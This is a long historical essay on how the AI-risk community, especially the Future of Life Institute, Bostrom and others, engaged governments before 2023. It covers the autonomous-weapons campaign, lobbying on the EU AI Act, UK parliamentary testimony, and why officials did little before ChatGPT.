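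FLI did not get its ban. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few military powers could block a treaty, and in 2019 the countries agreed only on non-binding principles. In 2021 a UN report suggested that autonomous weapons had attacked soldiers in Libya the year before. Russell, Tegmark and two of Tegmark's FLI colleagues then called for an immediate moratorium, according to FLI's *Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021). Another conference in Geneva that December ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

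Some experts disagreed with the campaign. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued for years that machines might obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers, and that a ban could therefore lead to more civilian deaths. The 2015 letter partly answers this, because an American robot that obeyed the laws of war would not help people whom a dictator attacked with a cheap one. Paul Scharre, the CNAS researcher whose work Open Philanthropy funded, complained that *Slaughterbots* assumed governments would mass-produce the drones and there would be no effective defences. Russell and several people from FLI replied that good defences did not exist, and that a treaty could stop arms companies from mass-producing the drones even if it couldn't stop every amateur from making them.

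The campaign is some evidence against the fear of a backlash among researchers, since thousands of them supported a request for a binding international rule. But few of them wanted to build what they were opposing, so they had little to lose. A law that restricted their own research would have been a much harder test of their support.

FLI was warning about killing on a large scale, and some of its members saw small armed drones as a possible weapon of mass destruction. But the danger came from the drones' owners, so a diplomat who watched the film would have learned very little about how an AI system might act against its owners' wishes.

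### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI held another private conference, at Asilomar in California, and produced 23 principles for AI. It included only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Many were about familiar subjects such as privacy, transparency and sharing the benefits of AI. One recommended "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers.

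The last few principles dealt directly with advanced AI. They recommended planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strict controls on any system that could improve or copy itself in a way that rapidly increased its abilities. None of the principles recommended that governments pass a particular law.

In August 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution that listed all 23 principles and supported them as guiding values for developing AI and making AI policy. This was an unusual success for the AI risk community, because many AI companies were based in California and the resolution openly mentioned existential risk five years before such language became common in politics.

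The resolution created no duties, budget or agency, so it is weak evidence that legislators had accepted the argument about catastrophe. They could approve of privacy and shared prosperity without thinking much about the principles near the end of the list. It suggests that officials could see a short, sober mention of existential risk without panicking. There was no sign that it led to a bad law or a Californian race to build superintelligence, but a resolution like this was unlikely to have much effect either way.

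### The United Nations and Washington

In June 2020 the UN Secretary-General published a plan for international cooperation on digital technology. FLI was the civil society organisation among the "champions" who worked with governments and UN agencies on the plan's AI recommendations. These covered decisions that people could explain, human accountability, and keeping machines from making life-and-death decisions. Again, the subject was mostly how people should use AI rather than how they might lose control of it. The plan also promised an advisory body on AI, which the Secretary-General did not set up until October 2023.

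In the United States, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal technical agency, to write voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. FLI sent comments while NIST was drafting it. The final version, from January 2023, advises developers to stop work safely on a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. NIST was thus willing to address catastrophic risk in an official document, though only as one item on a long list. Researchers at Berkeley had also pressed NIST on the subject, so its inclusion can't be credited to FLI alone.

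FLI also paid for lobbying in Congress. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists three lobbyists, including a former adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, a co-founder of the Senate's AI caucus. Four of the eight bills in the filings were annual spending bills that covered NIST, among other agencies. Another was the United States Innovation and Competition Act, which senators wanted largely because of worries about China. The list of bills suggests that FLI was interested in funding for standards and research, but it doesn't show what FLI asked for or whether its lobbyists mentioned catastrophe.

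### Volunteers and a very large gift

FLI did much of its early work with little money. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show no salaries before 2021, although FLI may have paid contractors. Digital Watch's *Future of Life Institute* described it as volunteer-run. FLI spent between $1.3 million and $3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, including grants to researchers, and $469,000 in 2020.

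Open Philanthropy gave FLI far less money than it spent on its work in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists general-support grants totaling $626,000 from 2017 to 2020. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET was almost 90 times as large.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that someone had sent him without asking. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, reports that Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for it, but FLI got about $500 million. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions that year and lost $123.6 million of it on sales of assets.

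| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $0.5 million | $670.5 million | $0.02 million |
| Total spending | $0.5 million | $16.1 million | $379.0 million |
| Salaries, including executives | none | $0.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Net assets at end of year | $2.4 million | $537.1 million | $11.6 million |

In 2022, FLI gave $372.7 million to other charities and spent $5.1 million on its own programmes, which covered biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. It was therefore not an enormous lobbying organisation, despite its large totals for that year. Its 2022 filings list two directors of policy, Mark Brakel and Jared Brown, who earned about $139,000 and $115,000. By comparison, technology companies and their associations spent €97 million on lobbying the EU in 2021, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report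 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence.

Such a large donation raises questions about FLI's independence. FLI says in *Finances* that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that he has no role in its decisions. Tallinn, who has also donated, has one of five votes on its board. Buterin's later complaint suggests that he didn't control FLI. He told Malwa's readers in 2026 that it had moved from a broad programme on existential risk to political campaigning that might have "authoritarian" results.

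### The gap in the European draft

FLI's most detailed requests before 2023 were about the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes it as bold for its time. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, including some in hiring, education, credit and policing. For example, a company selling software for choosing between job applicants would have to manage the software's risks, document how it worked, and make it accurate and secure.

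The Commission decided which rules applied to a system mainly by its intended purpose. That works for a program that screens job applications, but a large language model can write advertisements, summarise medical notes or help to screen applicants, and its developer may not intend any of these in particular. The developer could therefore avoid the high-risk requirements. A small company that built a hiring tool on top of the model would have to meet them, even though it had not trained the model and might be unable to find out why it made mistakes.

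FLI raised the problem in its response to the draft that August, asking the Commission to require an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses. According to a reading note on the response, *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI also wanted a new European AI board to be able to change the Act by itself, without restrictions. This would have helped the law keep up with the technology, but given a small body a great deal of power over a law that elected politicians had passed.

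Others in the AI risk community also responded. *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) welcomed the proposal six days later. Its co-authors included Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both wrote about the dangers of AI races. FLI was unusual because it went on to run a campaign.

### What FLI proposed and what the Council agreed

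In late 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the national governments' talks on the Act in the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI. The article mostly confirmed that these systems fell outside the Act unless someone gave them a purpose that it covered. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that the new article still did nothing about the harm such systems might cause.

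FLI drafted its own articles for the AI Act. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) and *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) proposed making the original developer responsible for a general-purpose system in most cases. The developer would have to look for foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, and register the system in a public database. An outside body would have to assess the system before anyone could sell it. The Commission's draft let most developers of high-risk systems do this assessment themselves, so FLI was asking for a stricter check on general-purpose AI than the draft required for many high-risk systems.

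The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022. It covered part of what FLI wanted:

| | FLI's proposal | The Council's text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All general-purpose AI systems | Those that might be used in a high-risk system |
| Requirements | Accuracy, robustness and security in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible | High-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later |
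| Check before sale | By an outside body | By the developer |
| Misuse | The developer assesses foreseeable misuse beforehand | The developer is exempt if it rules out high-risk uses in good faith, but must act if it learns of misuse |

ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, so it can't be the reason the Council had spent a year discussing general-purpose AI. Governments were willing to consider rules for such systems before the public had used a good chatbot, which is evidence against the idea that nobody in government would listen before 2023.

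FLI's own contribution is less clear. Both definitions of a general-purpose system mention image and speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering and translation, but the Slovenian text had already used that list, so FLI probably borrowed it. FLI also credited Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and a parliamentary committee with versions of several of its recommendations. Voss was not a dependable ally, because when two colleagues suggested in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT should count as high-risk, he objected that this would include many harmless activities.

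The Council had also left the hardest decisions to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory, in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), blamed this on pressure from large technology companies, which wanted the businesses using their models to be responsible for complying. The group is hostile to those companies, but its account draws partly on internal documents. On this evidence, a well-funded industry was a bigger obstacle to FLI than officials' ignorance of AI.

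FLI's proposal also had a weakness. Its definition depended on how many things a system could do rather than how powerful it was, so a fairly simple program with several uses might have needed an expensive outside assessment. In June 2023, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) was still comparing ways to define these systems. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's worry about making rules before anyone understood the technology, but the EU was going to pass a law anyway, and the gap would have remained if FLI had said nothing.

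### The arguments FLI used

In its 2022 papers for European officials, FLI described a language model that associated Muslims with violence, models that repeated extremist material or revealed personal data, and a test chatbot that had encouraged someone to commit suicide. It did not say that AI might cause human extinction. FLI argued that its rules would help European business, because if a few large American and Chinese developers met the requirements, hundreds of small European companies would not have to. It also wanted Europe to be a leader in AI and asked for better "sandboxes", which let companies test new AI under supervision, though people who feared faster progress might have found this request odd.

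FLI came closest to its older worry about superintelligence when it warned that larger AI systems would probably gain unexpected and possibly risky abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had learned to do arithmetic once it reached a certain size. FLI wanted the European AI board to watch for such abilities. An official could accept this without believing in superintelligence, and the monitoring might still have detected a very dangerous system.

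These arguments seem to have been a sensible choice for the audience, since the Act's stated aims were to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. FLI's staff may also have cared about model bias for its own sake. The campaign shows that someone worried about catastrophe could find useful things to ask for, and allies to ask with, without mentioning it. It doesn't show that officials would have rejected an argument about catastrophe, because FLI did not try the same proposal with one.

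FLI changed its approach after ChatGPT. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened with warnings from pioneers of the field about the "safety threat from advanced AI systems". By July 2023 those warnings were in the news, and repeating them was less risky.

### Allies and critics in AI ethics

Critics like Crawford, who wanted more attention on discrimination, had less to object to in FLI's work in Brussels. In November 2021 it joined more than 100 organisations in asking the EU to put fundamental rights first, in a statement that Amnesty International and others published. In October 2022 it published a letter in which ten groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, argued that developers of general-purpose AI should share responsibility for obeying the Act. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes their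 reason, that only a handful of very rich companies made these systems.

In its March 2022 paper, FLI also asked for legal protection for AI developers who reported dangers to the authorities. It referred to recent disputes over the employment of AI ethics experts and linked to an article about Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in 2020.

Gebru remained unconvinced, writing in *Wired* in November 2022 that effective altruists' version of AI safety was directing money towards imagined future dangers and helping companies build harmful systems. But in April 2023 she helped lead a policy brief, described in AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, that asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. Only weeks earlier she had criticised FLI over its open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems,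 yet she and FLI wanted much the same thing from this part of the European law.

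## What happened when officials did hear the warning?

Years before ChatGPT, officials in Washington and London sometimes heard that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. They usually listened politely, then either turned to more immediate problems or mentioned the danger in a document and did little about it. Often the person warning them had asked for little more than research.

### The White House in 2016

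In June 2016 the White House science office asked the public for information about AI, including how to keep it safe and under control. It received 161 replies, including ones from MIRI and FHI. Soares wrote in MIRI's reply that researchers could start work on the control problem straight away.

The government gave its view that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. The council expected general AI to be at least decades away. It judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, the council thought the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety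 problems that AI already caused, and fund research on the more distant ones.

This argument is weaker for treaties and new agencies because they take years to build, but hardly anyone in the AI risk community was asking for either in 2016.

The council had rejected superintelligence as a reason for new policy, but it took the problem more seriously as a subject for research. That October it also published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which called for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software. This included finding ways to confine such a system while evaluating it, and to check that it still followed its designers' goals. MIRI had worked on questions like these for years. The plan provided no money, but its priorities included much of what Soares wanted.

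President Obama knew the argument too. In an interview with *Wired* that autumn, he said he had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet" about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

### Musk asks for regulation

Musk had warned Obama in person at a private meeting in May 2015, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). Musk said that Obama understood the danger but was never going to consider it important enough to act on. This is only Musk's account, but it fits what Obama told *Wired*.

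In July 2017 Musk spoke to a meeting of American state governors. He called AI a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation before anything went wrong. He suggested that a public agency first learn what AI developers were doing, then write rules once it understood their work. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised. He had spent much of his time in office getting rid of regulations, and he didn't see how anyone could write new ones before knowing what they were dealing with. He asked Musk what he wanted policymakers to do apart from slowing down.

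Musk's suggestion partly answered Ducey, because the agency he proposed would have studied the technology before regulating it. But Musk had brought no draft law, and he was talking to the wrong officials. Governors could decide whether to allow driverless cars on their states' roads, but they had little control over research at Google or DeepMind. None of them seems to have set up the agency he described.

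### The security commission

The commission chaired by Eric Schmidt was in a better position to act. Congress had created it to advise on AI and national security, and its members included Matheny, the founder of CSET. Its final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages. In a short passage, the commission accepted that progress towards more general AI might come in leaps and bring new risks, and recommended that the United States monitor this progress and make sure AI systems stayed in line with the country's goals and values.

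The commission also wanted the United States to publicly declare that only a human could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But most of its recommendations were about staying ahead of China, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The possibility of losing control of general AI did not lead it to question whether the country should go faster.

### Advice to the House of Commons

Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016, according to the committee's transcript, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). (The University of Oxford gives the date as 24 March, apparently by mistake.) The committee already knew about the alarming version of the argument. Its chair, Nicola Blackwood, had begun the day by quoting Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Other members mentioned *The Terminator*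 and *Star Trek*, and at the end of the first panel Blackwood joked about drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that in surveys, the average expert gave AI an even chance of matching humans in almost every field by some time between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of doing so in the 2020s. He conceded that experts who had chosen to work on AI might be optimists. He said that AI this capable could transform society for better or worse, so it deserved attention even if it was decades away. An earlier witness, Nick Jennings, had told the committee that general AI was an extremely long way off.

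Blackwood then asked which questions legislators should be thinking about immediately. Cotton-Barratt answered that it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". But he wanted them to remember, when they made rules for the AI of the next few years, that much more capable systems might follow, because early arrangements could have "a bit of stickiness". He treated this worry about lock-in as a reason to write today's rules carefully rather than to avoid writing any.

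He also said that it is usually easier to wait until a technology exists before studying it, and that AI research should start early only because AI's effects might be so extreme. He asked the government to support academic work on whether it would be easy or hard to make machines act in line with human interests, since reasonable people disagreed.

Oxford later claimed some credit for the committee's call for a standing commission on AI, but the claim seems exaggerated, judging by the transcript. When the MP Matt Warman asked the witness whether Britain needed a council for AI ethics, he replied that the council the government was already planning for data science was probably about right for the time being. The MPs asked for more than he had. FHI may still have had some influence, because the committee had other evidence from the same people, including a joint written submission from FHI,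 CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. The government didn't create the commission in the form the MPs wanted, but in 2018 it set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on data and AI.

### What Bostrom told the House of Lords

Bostrom had an even better opportunity on 10 October 2017, as one of three witnesses at the opening session of the House of Lords inquiry into AI. A commentator at The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, complained in its *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks", although FHI's written evidence had been explicit about long-term safety.

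The House of Lords transcript mostly supports the complaint. The chair, Lord Clement-Jones, asked for the biggest opportunities and risks of the coming decade. Bostrom mentioned surveillance, including facial recognition in China, and autonomous weapons. Dame Wendy Hall, the computer scientist beside him, remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative", but he said nothing about superintelligence escaping human control or about human extinction.

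Part of the reason was that the question covered only ten years. But the peers gave Bostrom other openings. Viscount Ridley, who had debated with him in Mexico the year before, asked about general AI. The third witness, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, answered that there had been no substantial progress towards it and that it was "not in sight". Lord Giddens doubted that a machine could ever understand meaning. Bostrom replied that a modern system can learn what an apple is from pictures, and a robot can then handle real ones, whereas older programs only moved symbols around. He defended the idea that machines might come to understand the world, but did not explain why that might be dangerous.

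Wooldridge opposed a general AI law, and when Clement-Jones asked Bostrom whether he agreed, Bostrom said "Yes". He added that it might not be too early for people to commit to sharing the benefits of machine intelligence with all of humanity, though he was not proposing a law for next year. Ridley then read a line from the written evidence in which FHI asked the British government for a similar commitment. Bostrom suggested that Britain could "occupy the moral high ground" and that this would also help it attract talented researchers.

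Bostrom's other advice was about keeping up with foreign competitors. He described the Canadian government's C$125 million in funding and the ambitions of China and South Korea. He said that, DeepMind aside, Britain risked losing its lead unless it did what these governments were doing. Bostrom had helped to write the FHI model in which rivals give up safety to win a race, yet he encouraged national competition and did not warn the peers about it. He did stress that AI should benefit everyone. Still, what he said that afternoon gave more support to the fear that talking to politicians would speed up a race than a frank talk about losing control of AI would have.

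The transcript doesn't show why he held back. He may have been keeping to the question, or he may have thought that governments could do little so soon, as he told an audience in Dubai four months later. The session was also hurried, and by the end the chair was fitting two questions into about two minutes.

FHI's written warning still reached the committee. Wooldridge recalls in a University of Oxford account of the inquiry that select committees plan their hearings around the written evidence, and Ridley had plainly read FHI's. CSER also submitted *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), which began with the size of AI's benefits and who would receive them.

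In April 2018 the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee published its report, *AI in the UK*. The committee wrote in the summary, which The Entrepreneurs Network quotes, that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The peers had discussed machines far more intelligent than people, but believed the real risks and opportunities were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They also thought a general law for AI would be inappropriate at that stage, as Wooldridge and Bostrom had both advised.

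In its submission, Oxford claims credit for the peers' recommendations on doctoral places and misuse, but the hearing transcript gives little support for this. Wooldridge asked for more PhDs more than once at the hearing, while Bostrom came closest when he spoke about how hard it is to keep academics from leaving for industry. The other recommendation was that applicants for research grants should show they had thought about misuse. Bostrom did not propose this at the hearing, so any credit for it probably belongs to the written evidence.

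The submission also mentions Dafoe, who told a parliamentary group on AI that the subject was both a national and an international issue. The group quoted him and made the uncontroversial recommendation to look at AI policy from both angles. None of the British recommendations Oxford lists was specifically about preventing a catastrophe, although the Commons committee's proposed commission could have advised on limits to AI's progress.

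The peers' dismissal of superintelligence caused little argument. When the House debated the report that November, Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, welcomed it as "timely and balanced", according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

### Four experts and a disagreement

Bostrom was much more direct at a meeting in the House of Commons on 19 July 2018. The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, which Cambridge students had set up with the help of CSER researchers, invited four speakers to discuss how to make AI safe for humans. Rees chaired the meeting. The group's summary, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, dates it to 2017, but CSER says it was on a Thursday, which fits 2018, and one speaker posted her speech online in July 2018.

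Edward Felten of Princeton spoke first. As a deputy chief technology officer at the White House, he had helped lead the government's work on AI in 2016. He expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems that improved steadily, with no sudden explosion of intelligence. He told the audience to worry about people losing control, by building systems too complicated and interconnected for anyone to understand or secure, rather than about machines seizing it. He also feared that people would use AI to attack and oppress one another. He thought society could learn to manage such problems by experimenting while they were still growing slowly.

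Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, agreed that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely. She argued that thinking is a physical process that takes time, space and energy. A system that chooses two actions in a row from 100 options has 100², or 10,000, possible plans. With ten actions in a row, it has 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion. No machine can check every plan in a complicated world, so in her view nobody needed to fear an all-knowing one. She thought the law should hold people and companies accountable for what their systems did, so that they would have a reason to make the systems secure and open to inspection.

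Bostrom disagreed with both of them. He saw a real chance that a general AI superior to humans would appear within a few decades, and said policymakers should take the risk seriously even if they thought it unlikely. He considered it virtually certain that such systems would eventually harm humanity if nobody learned to control them, and he wanted more resources for research on control. Nine months after telling the Lords that Britain might lose its lead, he said an international race for AI should frighten people who already lived with nuclear weapons. He also asked whether AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration one day.

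Bryson published her objections afterwards. Bostrom had cited DeepMind's Go program as evidence of very rapid progress, and as a sign that AI could cope with the huge numbers of possibilities she had described. She replied that computers had improved at Go quite steadily, and that people had used graphs to predict to within a few months when computers would overtake human players. She also argued that because people designed Go to be enjoyable, success at it may not carry over to messier problems. She was most annoyed by his remark that researchers had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years. Engineers had worked on safe software for decades, and she had written her doctorate on a related subject in the 1990s.

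She had a good point about the engineers, but her point about Go is less reassuring than she intended. She admitted that people were surprised when the machine won because they had ignored its steady progress until it passed the human level. If officials can miss a change that was predictable to within months, gradual progress is also a reason to prepare early. A system that finds better plans than the people trying to stop it can also be dangerous without checking every plan.

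The last speaker, Shahar Avin of CSER, came closest to giving the politicians something to act on. He considered four things that governments might try to control. AI algorithms are ideas, and he doubted anyone could stop them from spreading. Computer hardware is easier to regulate because a few countries have most of it, but governments knew very little about what people were using it for. Governments could also regulate data, or influence the education and employment of AI researchers. A minister could have taken up the point about hardware and, as a modest first step, asked large users of computing power to tell the government what they were doing with it.

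However, an APPG is an informal group of members of both Houses that can't make policy or require the government to respond. Even a worried MP would have left knowing that two of the four experts thought Bostrom was wrong about the main danger.

### Cummings and the National AI Strategy

Dominic Cummings already thought the control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was an important problem when he became chief adviser to the new prime minister, Boris Johnson, in July 2019. That March he had published a long blog post, *On the referendum #31*, with "nuclear/AGI safety" in its title. He held the job, one of the most powerful in the British government, for sixteen months.

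No law, budget or office for preventing an AI catastrophe came out of that period. Cummings championed a new agency for ambitious scientific research, and the government committed £800 million to it, but its purpose was invention. He had to deal with Brexit and then a pandemic, and he left in November 2020. He may have raised AI safety in private, but no proposal from him on the subject seems to have become public while he was in office. His case suggests that a sympathetic official also needs time and a definite plan to act on the warning.

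Parliament kept asking about the danger, and in January 2021 the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning took evidence on the risks of technology from Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave, who co-wrote the paper on AI races.

The clearest official statement came in the government's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021), which said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It also promised closer monitoring of AI progress and said officials would work with the security services and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

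Some of this resembles what people in or near the AI risk community had just requested. In June 2021 Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther published *Future Proof*, a report from what is now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They asked the government to track AI research more closely and hire more people who understood it. In August Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a longer case for monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The timing and similar wording make some influence plausible, but the strategy does not identify who suggested the sentence, and civil servants had heard about the subject from several sources by then.

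The strategy was mainly about investment, skills and economic growth, and its promises on catastrophic risk included no new regulator or binding duty for AI developers. In July 2022 the government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, who would apply general principles that would not be legally binding at first.

### How officials responded

The occasions fall roughly into three groups:

| Response | Occasions |
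|---|---|
| Heard and rejected | The White House report of 2016; Musk's speech to the governors; the Lords report of 2018 |
| Heard and noted | The White House research plan; the American security commission; Britain's *National AI Strategy* |
| Heard without a policy request to act on | Cotton-Barratt's evidence to MPs; most of the 2018 meeting; Cummings's time in office |

The rejections differed. The White House and the Lords were deciding how much attention to give superintelligence, and neither turned down a specific measure to prevent a catastrophe. Only the governors reacted coolly to an open request to regulate AI as a technology that might end civilisation, and they were badly placed to grant it.

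The documents that noted the danger are more encouraging than they look, because officials had usually been asked for research or monitoring and had agreed to some of it, at least on paper. But a promise to monitor AI commits a government to very little. None of these officials had to accept or refuse a detailed law, so their replies can't show how they would have responded to one.

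## How much of governments' silence does the restraint explain?

Before 2023 the AI risk community mostly kept its warnings away from legislators, and governments did almost nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. The community's restraint explains that inaction only if the community could have been much more vocal, caution was what held it back, and governments would have acted on its warnings.

### Could the community have been much louder?

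In 2021 Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermist. He started from about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40 per cent of effective altruists named the long-term future as their top cause. That gives 2,600 people, though he thought the true number could be higher or lower. By comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters and 3.3 million vegetarians.

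Many of those few thousand people did not work on AI. The estimate also leaves out people who feared AI without being longtermists, but even with them the community was far too small to hold a mass protest or make a politician lose an election.

Lobbying takes fewer people. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET was $11 million a year, roughly a tenth of what technology companies and their associations spent lobbying the EU in 2021. Hardly anyone else was lobbying about AI catastrophe. American tax law makes it hard for a private foundation to pay for lobbying, but rich donors can fund it through other kinds of organisation. From 2021 FLI had hundreds of millions of dollars and did not object to lobbying.

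The community also had some access. Its members had given evidence to Parliament, and Musk had warned a president in person.

In 2023 the community showed how quickly it could speak out. In March, less than four months after ChatGPT came out, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Tegmark told reporters that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation (China Daily, 2023). FLI had published open letters since 2015, so it could have written one about losing control of AI years earlier.

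In 2018, the community could not have collected the same signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, has said that ChatGPT changed his mind about how urgent the problem was. The community could probably have paid for serious lobbying in two or three capitals, but the people it sent would have been less famous.

### Was caution the reason?

Muehlhauser put the blame first on a shortage of people. Few longtermists had the skills for AI governance, so most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area went to people who, as far as he knew, did not share its outlook. Even then, he struggled to find enough good projects to fund.

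He also explained that Open Philanthropy could have got round the shortage if it had known which goals were worth pursuing, because it could then have funded anyone who was good at pursuing them. A professional lobbyist, for example, can argue for a register of large AI projects without having any view on the far future. Doubt about what to ask for therefore made the shortage of people much worse, and much of that doubt was a fear of doing harm.

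FLI was willing to lobby and had plenty of money after Buterin's gift, yet its own programmes were still small in 2022. Caution about governments can't explain why they were small. FLI had held the money for little more than a year, though, and hiring good staff takes time.

Other people kept quiet because they thought governments were hopeless. But at least some of that pessimism faded when the public mood changed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky, who had dismissed government action in 2021, wrote in *TIME* that countries should agree to shut down all large AI training runs.

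Muehlhauser changed course just as fast. He published his tentative ideas for American policy in April 2023. Nobody had solved the strategic puzzles of 2021 by then, but officials had become more likely to listen. This suggests that uncertainty had never ruled out advocacy entirely. While officials seemed unlikely to listen, even a small risk of doing harm seemed to outweigh the likely benefit of asking.

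Caution was probably the main reason Open Philanthropy did not pay for a campaign. It is a weaker explanation for MIRI, which expected little from governments, and for the many people in the community who were students or technical researchers and would not have become lobbyists anyway.

### Would governments have responded?

The officials who heard the warning before 2023 mostly did little, but they had seldom received a detailed proposal to accept or refuse.

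The campaign against autonomous weapons had the support of thousands of scientists and a UN forum that was already discussing the subject, advantages that a campaign about catastrophic AI would have lacked. After seven years it still had no treaty, but any country at the forum could block one. A government would not have needed other countries' agreement to make AI companies report their largest projects, so the campaign is better evidence about the chances of a treaty than about the chances of a national rule.

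American local officials were fairly open to regulating AI before ChatGPT. In spring 2022, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), and 56 per cent agreed that the government should regulate AI. The officials were evenly split on whether its overall effects up to 2100 would be good or bad. Across the survey's two waves, 52 per cent said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI.

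The officials surveyed seemed open to advice, but the policy they supported most was stricter data privacy, and a county commissioner has no power over OpenAI. The survey suggests that dislike of regulation was not the main obstacle before 2023, even in a country known for disliking regulation. It doesn't show that anyone in power was ready to regulate AI because of a possible catastrophe.

The EU is a more encouraging case. By December 2022 its member governments had agreed to cover some general-purpose AI in the AI Act, after FLI and others had pressed for it. They were already writing a law, so advocates only had to get something added. Washington and London had no such bill to amend.

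More advocacy would probably have produced more hearings, more mentions in official strategies and perhaps a small monitoring team. A licensing law would have needed a government willing to risk losing political support to address a danger that most of its advisers thought was decades away.

### What changed in 2023

In 2023 the community became much louder and governments began to act. If nothing else had changed, this would be close to an experiment. But too much happened at once:

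| | Products and warnings | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; FLI publishes its letter | President Biden tries ChatGPT |
| April | | European legislators call for a summit; Britain sets up an AI taskforce |
| May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI; company heads and scientists sign a statement on extinction | The White House and Downing Street meet company heads |
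| July | | American companies make voluntary safety commitments |
| October and November | | Biden signs an executive order on AI; Britain holds a summit at Bletchley Park |

When Hatz and colleagues repeated their survey in May and June 2023, support for regulation had risen to 74 per cent overall, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Hatz and colleagues point out that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation, but they cannot rule out other influences in the same months.

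Journalists at the time did not separate the causes either. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers in "a state of panic" that June and mentioned both the extinction statement and ChatGPT. The causes are easier to separate by looking at the order of events, what officials said prompted them to act, and what they chose to do.

### Officials' own accounts

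According to a conference summary from the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ChatGPT brought AI to sudden public attention in February 2023. That was a month before FLI's letter.

In March Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed him ChatGPT. They asked it to explain a legal case, among other things (Varanasi, 2024). The profile *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar* says the United States responded because ChatGPT "had stunned the world", but that is the journalist's judgement, not Prabhakar's.

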